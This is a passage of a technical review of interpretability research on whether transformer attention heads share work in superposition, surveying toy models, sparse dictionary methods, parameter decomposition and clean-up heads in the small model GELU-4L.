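Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models that can be used to compare heads in one layer with heads in two. The task is a simplified version of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary … John gave … to", where the next word should be "Mary". Each sequence has two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model has to predict the name that appears only once. Six names gave 60 possible sequences, and the models had no MLPs or layer normalisation.

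A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads in one layer solved the task perfectly. The output of its first head was closest to the sum of the two names' vectors, and the output of its second head was closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two gives

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The second head subtracts the wrong name that the first head adds, much as head 1 cancels head 0. The two heads' roles overlapped somewhat, because the second head's output also lay partly along the sum of the names. Since the heads are in the same layer, the second head must determine from the tokens which name to subtract.

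Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. Without composition between the layers, it would be equivalent to the model with two heads in one layer. To test whether the second layer used the first layer's output, Adhikari subtracted that output from the second layer's query, key and value inputs in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 27% for the keys and 93% for the values. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so removing the query or value contribution made the model's answers systematically wrong.

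The second layer therefore reads the first layer's output, unlike the second head in the one-layer model. But this isn't evidence of clean-up, because a head can use its value input in many other ways. Adhikari measured the model's accuracy, not whether the second layer wrote the negative of the first layer's output.

### Is this superposition?

After working out the two-head algorithm, Anthropic's researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best name for their example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. A critic on LessWrong went further and argued that the task divides naturally between a head that copies and one that copies with a negative sign. In this view, a model with two or more heads isn't compressing anything, and the researchers counted more skip-trigrams than heads only because they had chosen skip-trigrams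 as their unit.

The LessWrong post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* makes the general case for the strict definition of superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions. A rotation of the space may perfectly separate features, however mixed they look at first, but only if they don't outnumber the dimensions.

One of the post's examples is a small neural network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. It can use the identity

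xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Some of the network's neurons respond to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who expected separate neurons for x and y would find them confusingly mixed, even though the network handles only two quantities. Similarly, one of Adhikari's heads writes a sum and the other writes a difference.

The post also points out that a one-layer transformer is not just a combination of skip-trigrams, because the softmax lets one token inhibit another. Head 1 relies on this inhibition, because the token [0] affects the prediction only by drawing attention away from the current token.

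The algorithm also avoids the usual drawbacks of superposition. In Anthropic's January 2024 model, which fits five units into two heads, the cross terms between units cause errors. In the two-head algorithm, each current token has its own entry in the lookup table, so adding another skip-trigram doesn't disturb the existing ones if the heads have enough dimensions. The skip-trigrams also don't have to be rare, and the method would work just as well if [0] appeared in half of all contexts.

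The best reason to keep the term is that it describes a practical problem. Anthropic warned in May 2023 that a circuit spread across several heads can mislead someone who has interpreted only part of it. Head 0 and head 1 can mislead in this way, whatever one calls their arrangement. *Gated Attention Blocks*, by Mathwin and colleagues, takes account of the July result and still uses "attention head superposition" for constructive and destructive interference between heads. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, likewise describes features in superposition as features spread across heads. Every skip-trigram in the two-head algorithm meets this looser definition, because the model needs both heads to predict the completion in the right contexts and only in those contexts.

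The algorithm also depends on the skip-trigrams having the same first token, so head 1 has only one condition to check. Suppose the model also has to learn [3]…[1] → [5] and [3]…[2] → [4]. Head 0 would have to promote both [4] and [5] after either current token. When head 1 attended to [0], it would have to suppress [5] if the current token was [1] and [4] if it was [2], but its OV circuit writes the same vector in both cases. Two heads could still solve this small example differently, with each handling one of the current tokens. With many such conflicts, however, a layer might not have enough heads, and the case for calling the result superposition would be stronger.

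Luger and colleagues use a stricter standard for real models. Their ideal example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any single head but clear from several heads viewed together. They exclude a group of heads that jointly track line breaks, because each head is interpretable on its own. The idealised two-head algorithm also fails this standard, since each head can be accurately described in one sentence. The trained models might meet it, depending on how their heads divide the skip-trigrams.

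## Evidence from trained language models, and methods that separate shared heads

Researchers don't know in advance which behaviours the heads have learned in a model trained on ordinary text. If they suspect that the heads share work, they have to find the attention units before they can study how those units map onto heads.

Inspecting one head at a time can show that it does several jobs, but not whether other heads share them. Gould and colleagues (2023) found that successor heads do several unrelated jobs, and Luger and colleagues describe an unusually clear example in Claude Haiku 3.5. An early head attends from each newline to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. The same head also connects the two parts of a year (the model receives 1776 as "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate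 cluster for each behaviour. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they haven't determined whether other heads share any of its three behaviours.

Most other methods train a new set of parts to imitate an attention layer, or to add up to its weights, while keeping only a few parts active at a time. A part that draws on several heads is evidence of sharing, but the evidence is indirect because the shape of the parts and the training penalties also affect how the parts divide up the layer.

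### Gated attention blocks

Mathwin and colleagues tested their method on small models where they could check the answer. The method replaces a trained attention layer with a larger one that must produce the same outputs while using as few heads as possible to carry information between any two positions.

The new layer has twice as many heads as the old one. Each head has its own QK and OV circuits, plus a gate for every pair of positions. With x_i and x_j for the residual stream at the two positions, the gate is

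G_ij = clamp( (x_i W_QG + b_QG) · (x_j W_KG + b_KG) )

where the clamp turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. The head then uses A_ij G_ij in place of its attention weight A_ij. A gate of 0 switches the head off completely between those two positions, which a softmax alone can't do. The gate vectors are shorter than the head's own queries and keys, so each gate can respond to only a limited range of token pairs.

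Training minimises the copy's squared error on the original layer's inputs and outputs, plus a penalty on the gates. This L0.6 penalty rises with the sum of the gates across heads, each raised to the power 0.6. For one fully open gate the sum is 1, for two half-open gates it is 1.32, and for four quarter-open gates it is 1.74. Without the exponent, the sum would be 1 in all three cases, so the power below one is what penalises sharing across heads. The layer could still keep the penalty low by combining tiny gates with huge OV weights, so Mathwin and colleagues normalise the value and output weights to prevent this.

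In the four-head model with five skip-trigrams, one skip-trigram depended on all four heads. In the eight-head replacement, each of the five depended on a single head. The method also worked on two more trained models and on models with hand-set weights.

This shows that the method can undo a known case of sharing, but it doesn't show that language models contain such cases. The penalty is also specific to OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, because it applies only when several heads attend from the same current token to the same source token. Greenspan and Wynroe's two heads usually attend to different source tokens, so the penalty would leave them mostly unchanged. A method that replaces one layer at a time also can't remove sharing between layers.

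### Autoencoders on what heads write

To study real language models, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a vector into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each active feature. It is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping few features active.

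Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. The input is the combined output of all heads at one position, so a feature can draw on any number of heads. Because the encoder is linear up to its final threshold, a researcher can split a feature's activation into contributions from each head and each source position:

activation of feature f at position i = Σ_h Σ_j (vector that head h moved from j to i) · e_f

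Here e_f is the direction the encoder uses to detect feature f, and the formula leaves out constant terms. He et al. cite this work and an earlier study of a model trained on the board game Othello as showing that several heads can contribute to one feature. They count such features as evidence of superposition, assuming that each feature represents one thing.

Even if it does, redundant heads that write the same direction would look the same. Averages can also mislead because, as Jermyn and colleagues point out, each head's contribution varies from prompt to prompt, so these features have no fixed assignment to heads. If one head supplied a feature in English prose and another supplied it in computer code, an average over many texts would make the feature appear to be spread over both heads, although they never produce it together.

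### Multitoken transcoders

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn and colleagues describe a method that gives every feature a fixed share in each head. A multitoken transcoder takes in the residual stream at every position of a text, just before a layer, and predicts what the attention layer will write (or, in another version, the residual stream after the whole layer). At position i, feature f contributes

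Σ_j ( Σ_h c_fh A^h_ij ) a_f(x_j) d_f

An encoder computes a_f(x_j), the feature's activation at source position j. The matrix A^h is the attention pattern of head h, recorded from the original model. The numbers c_fh form the feature's head loading vector, which combines the recorded patterns into one pattern for that feature. The feature writes along the direction d_f. Training adjusts the encoder, the loadings and the directions, but not the recorded patterns. An extra pattern, in which every token attends only to itself, accounts for features that don't move information between positions.

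For example, suppose a feature has loadings of 0.7 on head 1 and 0.3 on head 2. If head 1 gives a source token a weight of 0.6 and head 2 gives it 0.9, the feature's weight on that token is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. In induction, a model continues a repeated phrase the way the phrase continued earlier. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads and often had nearly identical loadings. Other clusters of features with similar loadings dealt with delimiters or with the current token's place in a sentence.

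To test for sharing, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They call the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

"Moderate" seems about right, because redundancy could account for much of the gap. Suppose three heads copy the same name, each with a slightly different attention pattern. An ordinary multitoken transcoder can represent this with one active feature that has three loadings. The single-head version needs three active features to match all three patterns accurately, even though any one of the heads could do the job alone.

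Polysemantic heads could explain the unrelated token pairs. A feature tied to one head inherits that head's whole attention pattern, including attention that serves the head's other functions. A feature that loads on several heads can remove some of this unwanted attention by subtracting another head's pattern, though the original model may never do this subtraction. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and they don't know what these features do.

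### One dictionary for two layers

The multitoken transcoders covered one layer at a time, so Jermyn and colleagues looked for sharing between layers by training sparse autoencoders on value vectors. These are the short vectors x_j W_V that a head computes at each source position and then moves in proportion to its attention weights. They chose layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. One autoencoder took the value vectors of all heads in layer 4, another took those in layer 10, and a third took both sets together.

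At the same normalised error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. With equal numbers of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence of cross-layer attention representations, a stronger conclusion than they drew about sharing within a layer.

But two layers can represent the same information without their heads using it for the same purpose. If the residual stream at layer 4 encodes that a token is a surname, it probably still does at layer 10, and the value vectors in both layers can reflect it. Two separate autoencoders then need one feature each for this information, while the joint autoencoder needs only one in total. If this were true of every feature, the joint autoencoder would need exactly half as many features as the other two combined, even if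 the heads in layers 4 and 10 used the information for unrelated purposes.

The value vectors also exist whether or not any later token attends to them, so the experiment shows only that the heads have similar information available. To show that the heads divide the work of moving that information, we would need to test what they move and what happens without them.

### The replacement layer that did not work

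Anthropic's first plan was more ambitious. Jermyn and colleagues trained an attention layer with many more heads to produce the same outputs as the original layer. They wanted each new head to be one attention unit with its own QK circuit, so that they could also see why the model attends where it does.

The layer needs a penalty that separates unrelated behaviours without breaking up a single large one. Jermyn and colleagues settled on a penalty for each head of the form

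( ‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖ )^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

where the double bars stand for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm grows with both the number of independent directions a matrix uses and how strongly it uses them.

A simplified calculation shows why β has to lie in this range. Suppose every direction has strength 1. One head that implements two unrelated skip-trigrams uses two directions in each circuit and has a penalty of (2 × 2)^β, while two separate heads have a penalty of 1 each. For an induction behaviour that matches on four directions and copies four others, a single head has a penalty of (4 × 4)^β. Splitting the copying across four heads gives each a penalty of (4 × 1)^β, because each must still do all the matching.

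| Arrangement | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skip-trigrams in one head | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Two skip-trigrams in two heads | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Induction in one head | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Induction in four heads | 8 | 11.3 | 16 |

At values between 0.5 and 1, the optimal solution separates the skip-trigrams and keeps the induction behaviour whole. There is no incentive to separate the skip-trigrams at 0.5 or to keep the induction behaviour whole at 1.

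Some heads of the new layer did implement particular skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Large numbers of heads were hard to train efficiently, and there was no clear measure for choosing among the many possible penalties and settings. Jermyn and colleagues think their training setup most likely caused the problems and that the approach could probably be made to work, though not easily. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that separable units don't exist. Because it failed, their positive results come only from methods that take the model's attention patterns as given.

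### Lorsa: thousands of one-dimensional heads

He and colleagues did train a wide replacement layer, by making its heads much simpler. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, takes the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict its output. Each Lorsa unit reads a single number from each source position and writes along a single direction. Its activation at position i is

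z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where v_j is the number read at position j and A_ij is the unit's attention weight. At every position, only the K units with the largest activations write anything.

For each 12-head attention layer of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues trained about 6,000 units, with 64 active at a time. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained about 32,000, with 128 active at a time. They used 800 million tokens of training data for each model.

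Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa learns its own QK circuits. These couldn't be made as simple as the OV circuits, because performance fell sharply when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. He and colleagues therefore kept the full 64 or 128 dimensions and saved parameters by letting groups of units share a QK circuit. For Pythia-160M, the 6,000 units share 96 QK circuits, so they have only 96 different attention patterns, compared with 12 from the original layer's heads. He and colleagues acknowledge that a group of units with the same QK circuit is almost identical to an ordinary head with a sparsity rule on its output.

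Learning new QK circuits also improved Lorsa's reconstruction fairly little. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained with QK circuits learned from scratch, and 12.4% with the original ones.

Many units are easy to describe. Some perform induction only for surnames, others only for abbreviations or only in Italian. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found units that fetch numbers for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", one unit responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. A language model also wrote descriptions of Lorsa units and of ordinary autoencoder features, then used them to predict activations. The predictions were about equally good for both, with Lorsa ahead in 6 of 24 comparisons, behind in 3 and tied in 15.

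#### How many units are spread over several heads?

In their main text, He et al. state that about 25% of the units in Pythia-160M are spread over several original heads, but in their appendix they put the figure at about half. They don't explain the difference. In the appendix, they also report that about a quarter of units involve two heads and another quarter involve three or more, so the 25% figure may refer to just one of these groups.

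To measure the spread, He and colleagues express each original head's output as a weighted sum of the Lorsa units' outputs. The weight on a unit is that head's contribution to it. The contributions to any one unit add up to about one because the heads' combined output nearly equals the units' combined output. They average these contributions over more than a million tokens, then count the smallest number of heads whose contributions to a unit total more than 90%.

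Under this definition, a unit that gets 89% from one head and 11% from another counts as spread over two heads, just like a unit that gets half from each. Because of the averaging, a unit that comes entirely from one head in some texts and entirely from another in the rest also counts as spread. The weights can also be unstable when units write in similar directions. If two units write (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), a head that writes (1, −0.1) gets a weight of 2 on the first and −1 on the second, although its output is close to both. The proportion of spread units is therefore a rough figure, regardless of how the spread is interpreted.

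The best individual example is an induction unit for the word "you". When the current word, such as "thank" or "with", was followed by "you" earlier in the text, the unit attends to that earlier "you" and raises the logit of "you". Heads 0 and 7 in layer 5 contribute almost equally to this unit. Both are induction heads, but the even split would have been hard to guess from a general induction test, in which path patching gave head 0 a score of 4.00 and head 7 only 0.62.

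This unit involves more than one head, so it meets one of He and colleagues' two criteria for attention superposition. But the two heads may be redundant, with the unit representing what both do. Ablating each head in turn on texts where the unit is active would test this.

### Taking the weights apart

Lorsa and the transcoders imitate a layer's behavior, so they can succeed even if they compute it differently from the original. Parameter decomposition avoids part of this problem by dividing up the model's own weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied an early version of this method to a toy model of induction. The method found one part in each query and key matrix, one in the first layer's value matrix, and eleven in the second layer's value matrix.

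Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. The method writes every weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs for each token. Training removes the subcomponents predicted to be unneeded, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. Another penalty keeps the number of needed subcomponents small.

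The result was about 10,000 subcomponents in regular use, and the model needed about 205 of them at a given token. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, 15 subcomponents belonged to the query matrix and 48 to the key matrix.

These matrices contain the weights of all six heads side by side, so a single subcomponent can affect every head. Suppose query subcomponent q reads direction v_q and writes the vector u_q^h into the query of head h, and key subcomponent k does the same with v_k and u_k^h. Together they add

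(x_i · v_q) (u_q^h · R u_k^h) (x_j · v_k)

to the attention score of head h, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between positions i and j. The outer factors are the same for every head. Only the middle one differs, so one pair of subcomponents can produce related attention patterns in several heads at once.

Most query and key subcomponents had substantial weights in more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only indirect evidence, and also tested a particular behaviour, attention to the previous token. Many models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model it was head 1, but several other heads in the layer also attended to recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both needed at nearly every token, interacted strongly at short distances in most of the heads. Ablating that query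 subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

This is a causal result in a trained language model, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison of reconstruction errors. It shows that one subcomponent of the decomposition controls several heads, but the method can produce such a subcomponent even if the heads don't cooperate in any further sense. For example, if six heads each have a constant bias toward recent tokens, and their queries all read the same direction, one subcomponent can represent that behavior more efficiently than six. Ablating the subcomponent's weights in one head at a time would show whether the model depends on them jointly.

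Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether the heads move the same information. The directions that the heads read from the residual stream overlapped about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. This is evidence against redundancy, and they suggest that several heads may attend to the previous token because one head can't carry enough information about it. That would be an example of a unit too large for one head, a possibility so far supported only by an argument about head size. But they describe the effects as very weak, and two of the heads had OV matrices that were more similar than expected by chance.

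The detection of phrases such as "it is" and "there is" was less widely spread. A query subcomponent that helps with this, for forms of "to be" and similar verbs, had most of its weight in head 3, some in head 5 and very little elsewhere.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have found superposition. They prefer to reserve "attention head superposition" for layers that perform more computations than there are heads sharing them, and they say this may not happen in general. Counting subcomponents wouldn't establish it, because a behaviour can use several subcomponents and share them with other behaviours.

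The decomposition is also imperfect. Randomly removing subcomponents that the method classed as unneeded raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about the same as the original model's loss after 27% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations found some that made the model's predictions useless. Some interactions that the method classes as unneeded evidently matter in certain combinations.

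*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a related decomposition to retrace a known circuit for completing a sentence about John and Mary. In one head that detects repeated names, components that respond mainly to "John" contributed most to the attention between the two occurrences of the name, and ablating these components greatly weakened that attention. The paper analyses one head at a time, starting with the head that shows each behaviour most clearly. This helps explain that head but can't show how much other heads contribute to the behaviour.

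### Which heads carry an influence on a particular text

Anthropic's follow-up work instead uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. Earlier graphs added up the contributions of all heads, so they showed that information had moved from one word to another but not which heads had moved it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) calculate each head's contribution.

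They start with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. If a source feature has direction v_s and activation a_s, and a target feature in the next layer has direction v_t and activation a_t, the contribution of head h to the link between them is

a_s a_t (v_s W_V^h W_O^h · v_t) A^h_ts

where A^h_ts is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. Nothing in this step learns a new set of attention units, so it can't split or merge them. Kamath and colleagues had also tried multitoken transcoders and autoencoders on attention outputs, but both accumulated errors from layer to layer until the errors dominated the graphs.

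In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku read "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicted "Sally". A small set of heads linked the first "Sally" to the prediction. Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with the largest contributions and removed from those heads' keys the features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead.

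To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many interventions were enough. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, which would mean that many of the heads are backups. Counting the heads that must be disabled can therefore overstate how many normally share the work.

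Another example involves yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to the banana when the two match, and others when they don't. Amplifying the output of one of these heads could reverse the model's answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Kamath and colleagues speculate that different heads check different aspects of a statement. If so, the heads would contribute separate evidence to the same conclusion, and a researcher could understand each one by itself.

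### What a dictionary can create by itself

Every method that learns new units requires a choice about how large a unit can be. Luger and colleagues point out that each unit in attention-output autoencoders, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa writes along a single direction. A behaviour that needs many directions, such as copying whatever word comes next, is therefore split into many units. Lorsa's separate induction units for surnames, abbreviations and Italian may be parts of one general behaviour. If so, dozens of units in one head wouldn't mean that the head has dozens of jobs.

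Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural unit size by grouping features with similar head loadings. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no gap between small and large groups, although the researchers had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction. Features from layers 4 and 10 together gave the same result. So there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing units, and no agreed number of units to compare with the number of heads.

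Learned features can also cancel each other when nothing in the original model causes them to. In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained features to reproduce the attention patterns of all heads in a layer from their queries and keys. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reproduction. When features could affect each head positively or negatively, the rest tended to cancel out, with half raising attention scores and half lowering them. These features made the dictionary less sparse but no more accurate, which puzzled Jermyn and colleagues. Someone who saw two such opposing features in a dictionary might easily mistake one of them for clean-up.

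Smaller loadings can also be hard to interpret. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the weights between features when a network packs the features into too few dimensions. Some of these weights help the network, while others are side effects of the packing that do nothing useful or even harm its predictions. In their more realistic toy model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones didn't separate them. Their models had no attention heads, but if the same thing happens in attention layers, a unit with modest loadings on five heads might depend on only one or two of them, and its other loadings might be side effects.

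Parameter decomposition can also fail, because it assumes that a model's weights are a sum of parts. Olah and colleagues give a simple counterexample. If a network has to double two features and stores them as the positive and negative directions of a single dimension, one weight of 2 doubles both. Each feature uses the whole weight, so splitting it into 1 + 1 would give each feature a weight of 1 instead of the 2 it needs.

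In their toy models, two networks trained from different random starting points had matching useful weights but different interference. This suggests retraining the dictionary to check whether a unit's head loadings reappear. If they do, the unit is less likely to be an accident of training, but it could still reflect either sharing or redundancy.

Jermyn and colleagues ended their 2025 notes more confident that models have attention superposition, both across heads and across layers, but they asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, still suspected that some units are spread over several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". These statements are compatible because better reconstruction with shared heads can make superposition more plausible without identifying a case of it.

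Luger and colleagues would also like to see an example of a behaviour carried by the weak attention of many heads, all of which look easy to interpret when they attend strongly. Researchers usually begin by studying each head on the texts where it is most active, which would miss such a behaviour. Anthropic once found an equivalent case in neurons, where a feature for Hebrew text was hidden in the weak activations of many neurons that each seemed to be about something else.

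## Heads that erase what earlier heads wrote

Researchers have one well-measured example of clean-up, though it comes from a very small language model. In the four-layer transformer GELU-4L, six heads in one layer together remove most of what a single earlier head wrote.

### More writers than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues suggested that some heads and neurons delete old information because the residual stream has too few dimensions for everything that components write to it. GELU-4L is one of twelve tiny language models that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. According to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, all twelve have a residual stream of 512 dimensions and were trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code.

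GELU-4L has eight heads in each layer. If they divide the width of the stream equally, as heads usually do, each has 64 dimensions. The number of MLP neurons is less certain. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformerConfig*, a documentation page for a software library that can load the model, gives a default of four neurons per dimension of the stream, which would be 2,048 per layer.

| Source of output | Per layer | All four layers |
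|---|---|---|
| Heads (8 × 64 dimensions) | 512 | 2,048 |
| MLP neurons (4 × 512) | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Total | 2,560 | 10,240 |

The total is 20 times the width of the stream. The first two layers alone output 5,120 dimensions, ten times as many as the stream has.

This count gives a possible reason for deletion, but it doesn't show that the stream is full. A neuron that is inactive on a token writes almost nothing there, and superposition lets the stream carry more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found that in large models, the token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free.

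Their evidence for deletion was suggestive and came from the weights. Some MLP neurons read one direction and write in nearly the opposite direction, so when they activate, they subtract some of what they read. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it doesn't rotate. If a head attends only to its own position, an eigenvalue of −1 erases the stream's content along that direction, −0.5 removes half of it, and −2 reverses its sign without changing its size.

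Elhage and colleagues point out that heads and neurons with such weights might delete information only in some cases. The deletion could then be part of the model's reasoning about a text rather than routine cleanup. For example, a model might first represent "Washington" as a city and remove that information once the context shows that it is a person. Researchers can't tell from the weights alone how often a deletion happens or what triggers it.

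### Write, use, remove, reuse

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) looked for deletion in GELU-4L's activations instead. They define deletion as three steps within a single run of the model. First, a writer head or another component adds its output to the residual stream. Later components then read and use this output. Finally, a clean-up head also reads the output and writes its negative, which removes it from the stream.

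If the purpose of the removal is to free space, a later part of the model should use the cleared direction. Later components could write new information along it, or the unembedding could read it without interference from the old content. Janiak and colleagues didn't test whether either happens in GELU-4L.

They also didn't directly test which components use the writer's output before it is removed. Their experiments measure only how long the output stays in the stream and what removes it. Some components probably do use it, since the model would gain nothing by writing a vector only to remove it.

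### Measuring how much is left

To track a writer's output through the model, Janiak and colleagues introduced the projection ratio:

projection ratio of a on b = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the writer's output, ‖b‖² is its squared length, and a is the vector to compare with it, such as the residual stream at a later point. A ratio of 1 means that a contains all of b, and a ratio of 0 means that a is perpendicular to b. When a is the output of another head, a negative ratio means that this output has a component in the direction opposite to b.

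In this made-up example, the stream has three dimensions and the writer head outputs b = (2, 1, 0), which has squared length 5.

| Component | Vector it adds | Ratio of this vector on b | Stream afterwards | Ratio of the stream on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | (−1, 2, 3) | 0 |
| Writer head | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 3, 3) | 1 |
| MLP | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | (1, 3, 7) | 1 |
| Clean-up head 1 | (−1, −0.5, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 2.5, 7) | 0.5 |
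| Clean-up head 2 | (−1, 0, 2) | −0.4 | (−1, 2.5, 9) | 0.1 |

The ratios add in the same way as the vectors, so a researcher can divide a removal among several heads. Clean-up head 1 removes 50% of the writer's output and clean-up head 2 removes 40%, which leaves 10%.

The writer's output has to be b in every comparison, because the result is a share of that output only if the divisor is the output's squared length, and ratios with different divisors can't be added. At one point, Janiak and colleagues describe the calculation with the writer's output as a instead.

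The information can remain even when the ratio is near zero. Suppose the writer adds (2, 1, 0) when the text is in French and nothing otherwise. If a later head responds by writing (−2, −1, 2), the ratio falls to zero, but the head has only moved the information to the third coordinate, which now indicates that the text is French.

The ratio can also be misleading when the writer's output is small. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors times the length of a, divided by the length of b. If the writer's output has length 0.1, an unrelated head that writes a vector of length 2 with a cosine of only −0.05 has a ratio of −1, so it would seem to erase the writer's output completely by coincidence. Measuring the ratio on many texts helps, because such a coincidence is unlikely to have the same sign every time.

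### Six heads against one

Janiak and colleagues ran GELU-4L on 300 random samples of its training data and compared the output of every head and MLP with the later states of the stream. They found the most interesting pattern for L0H2, which is head 2 in layer 0. (Both numbers start from zero, so layer 2 is the model's third layer.)

The median projection ratio of the residual stream onto L0H2's output was close to 0 before the head wrote and about 1 immediately afterwards. It stayed near 1 through the rest of layer 0 and all of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. The output was therefore available to two MLPs and one full layer of attention heads before most of it disappeared.

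Six of the eight heads in layer 2, numbered 2 to 7, consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Together, they removed a median of 90.7% of that output. The quartiles were 70.0% and 112.8%, so in a quarter of cases the six heads subtracted at least 112.8%, which left some of the opposite vector in the residual stream. The researchers think most of the variation is between positions in a text rather than between texts.

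This median leaves 9.3%, slightly less than the measured ratio of 0.12. A small mismatch is expected because the median of a sum needn't equal the sum of the medians, and the other two heads in the layer may also write a little along the same direction. The ratio doesn't start at exactly 1 because the outputs of the other heads in layer 0 aren't exactly perpendicular to L0H2's.

### Removing the writer from the clean-up heads' input

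These measurements don't show whether the six heads read L0H2's output or write in the opposite direction without reading it, as the cancelling head does in Anthropic's two-head algorithm.

Janiak and colleagues used activation patching on the V-composition between L0H2 and the clean-up heads, subtracting L0H2's output from the residual stream that the clean-up heads use to compute their values. The clean-up heads' attention weights stayed the same, and every other component still received L0H2's output.

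| Median after the attention heads of layer 2 | Normal run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the stream on L0H2's output | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Ratios of the individual clean-up heads | consistently negative | close to 0 |

The removal mostly stopped, so the heads mainly reverse what they read from L0H2. Because the attention weights were fixed, the patch took away exactly the part of the heads' output that came directly from L0H2, apart from a possible change in layer normalisation's scaling.

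Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the removal in layer 2 depends on V-composition. This is consistent with a ratio of about 1.05 just before the heads write, because the ratio would then drop by 0.93 in the normal run and by 0.14, or 15% as much, in the patched run.

The remaining 15% could have several causes. An MLP in layer 0 or a component in layer 1 might read L0H2's output and write something similar, which the heads in layer 2 could then reverse. The patch wouldn't block this indirect route. The layer 2 heads might also recalculate part of the vector from the embeddings, or write a fixed vector that partly opposes it.

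The ratio also falls after layer 2, which suggests to Janiak and colleagues that later components help with the removal too. They didn't apply the same patch to those components, so it is unknown whether the components read L0H2's output directly.

### Erasing at one position what a head reads at others

A head that attends only to its own position can easily erase what an earlier head wrote there. But heads usually spread their attention over many positions, so a clean-up head reads L0H2's output at earlier positions but has to cancel L0H2's output at its own position.

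Write y_k for L0H2's output at position k, and B_ik for the clean-up head's attention from position i to position k. To keep the algebra simple, suppose one clean-up head writes the exact negative of everything it reads from L0H2. At position i, this leaves

y_i − Σ_k B_ik y_k

Now split each y_k into a vector m that is the same at every position and a remainder d_k that varies. Since the attention weights sum to one, m cancels completely wherever the head attends. What is left is

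d_i − Σ_k B_ik d_k

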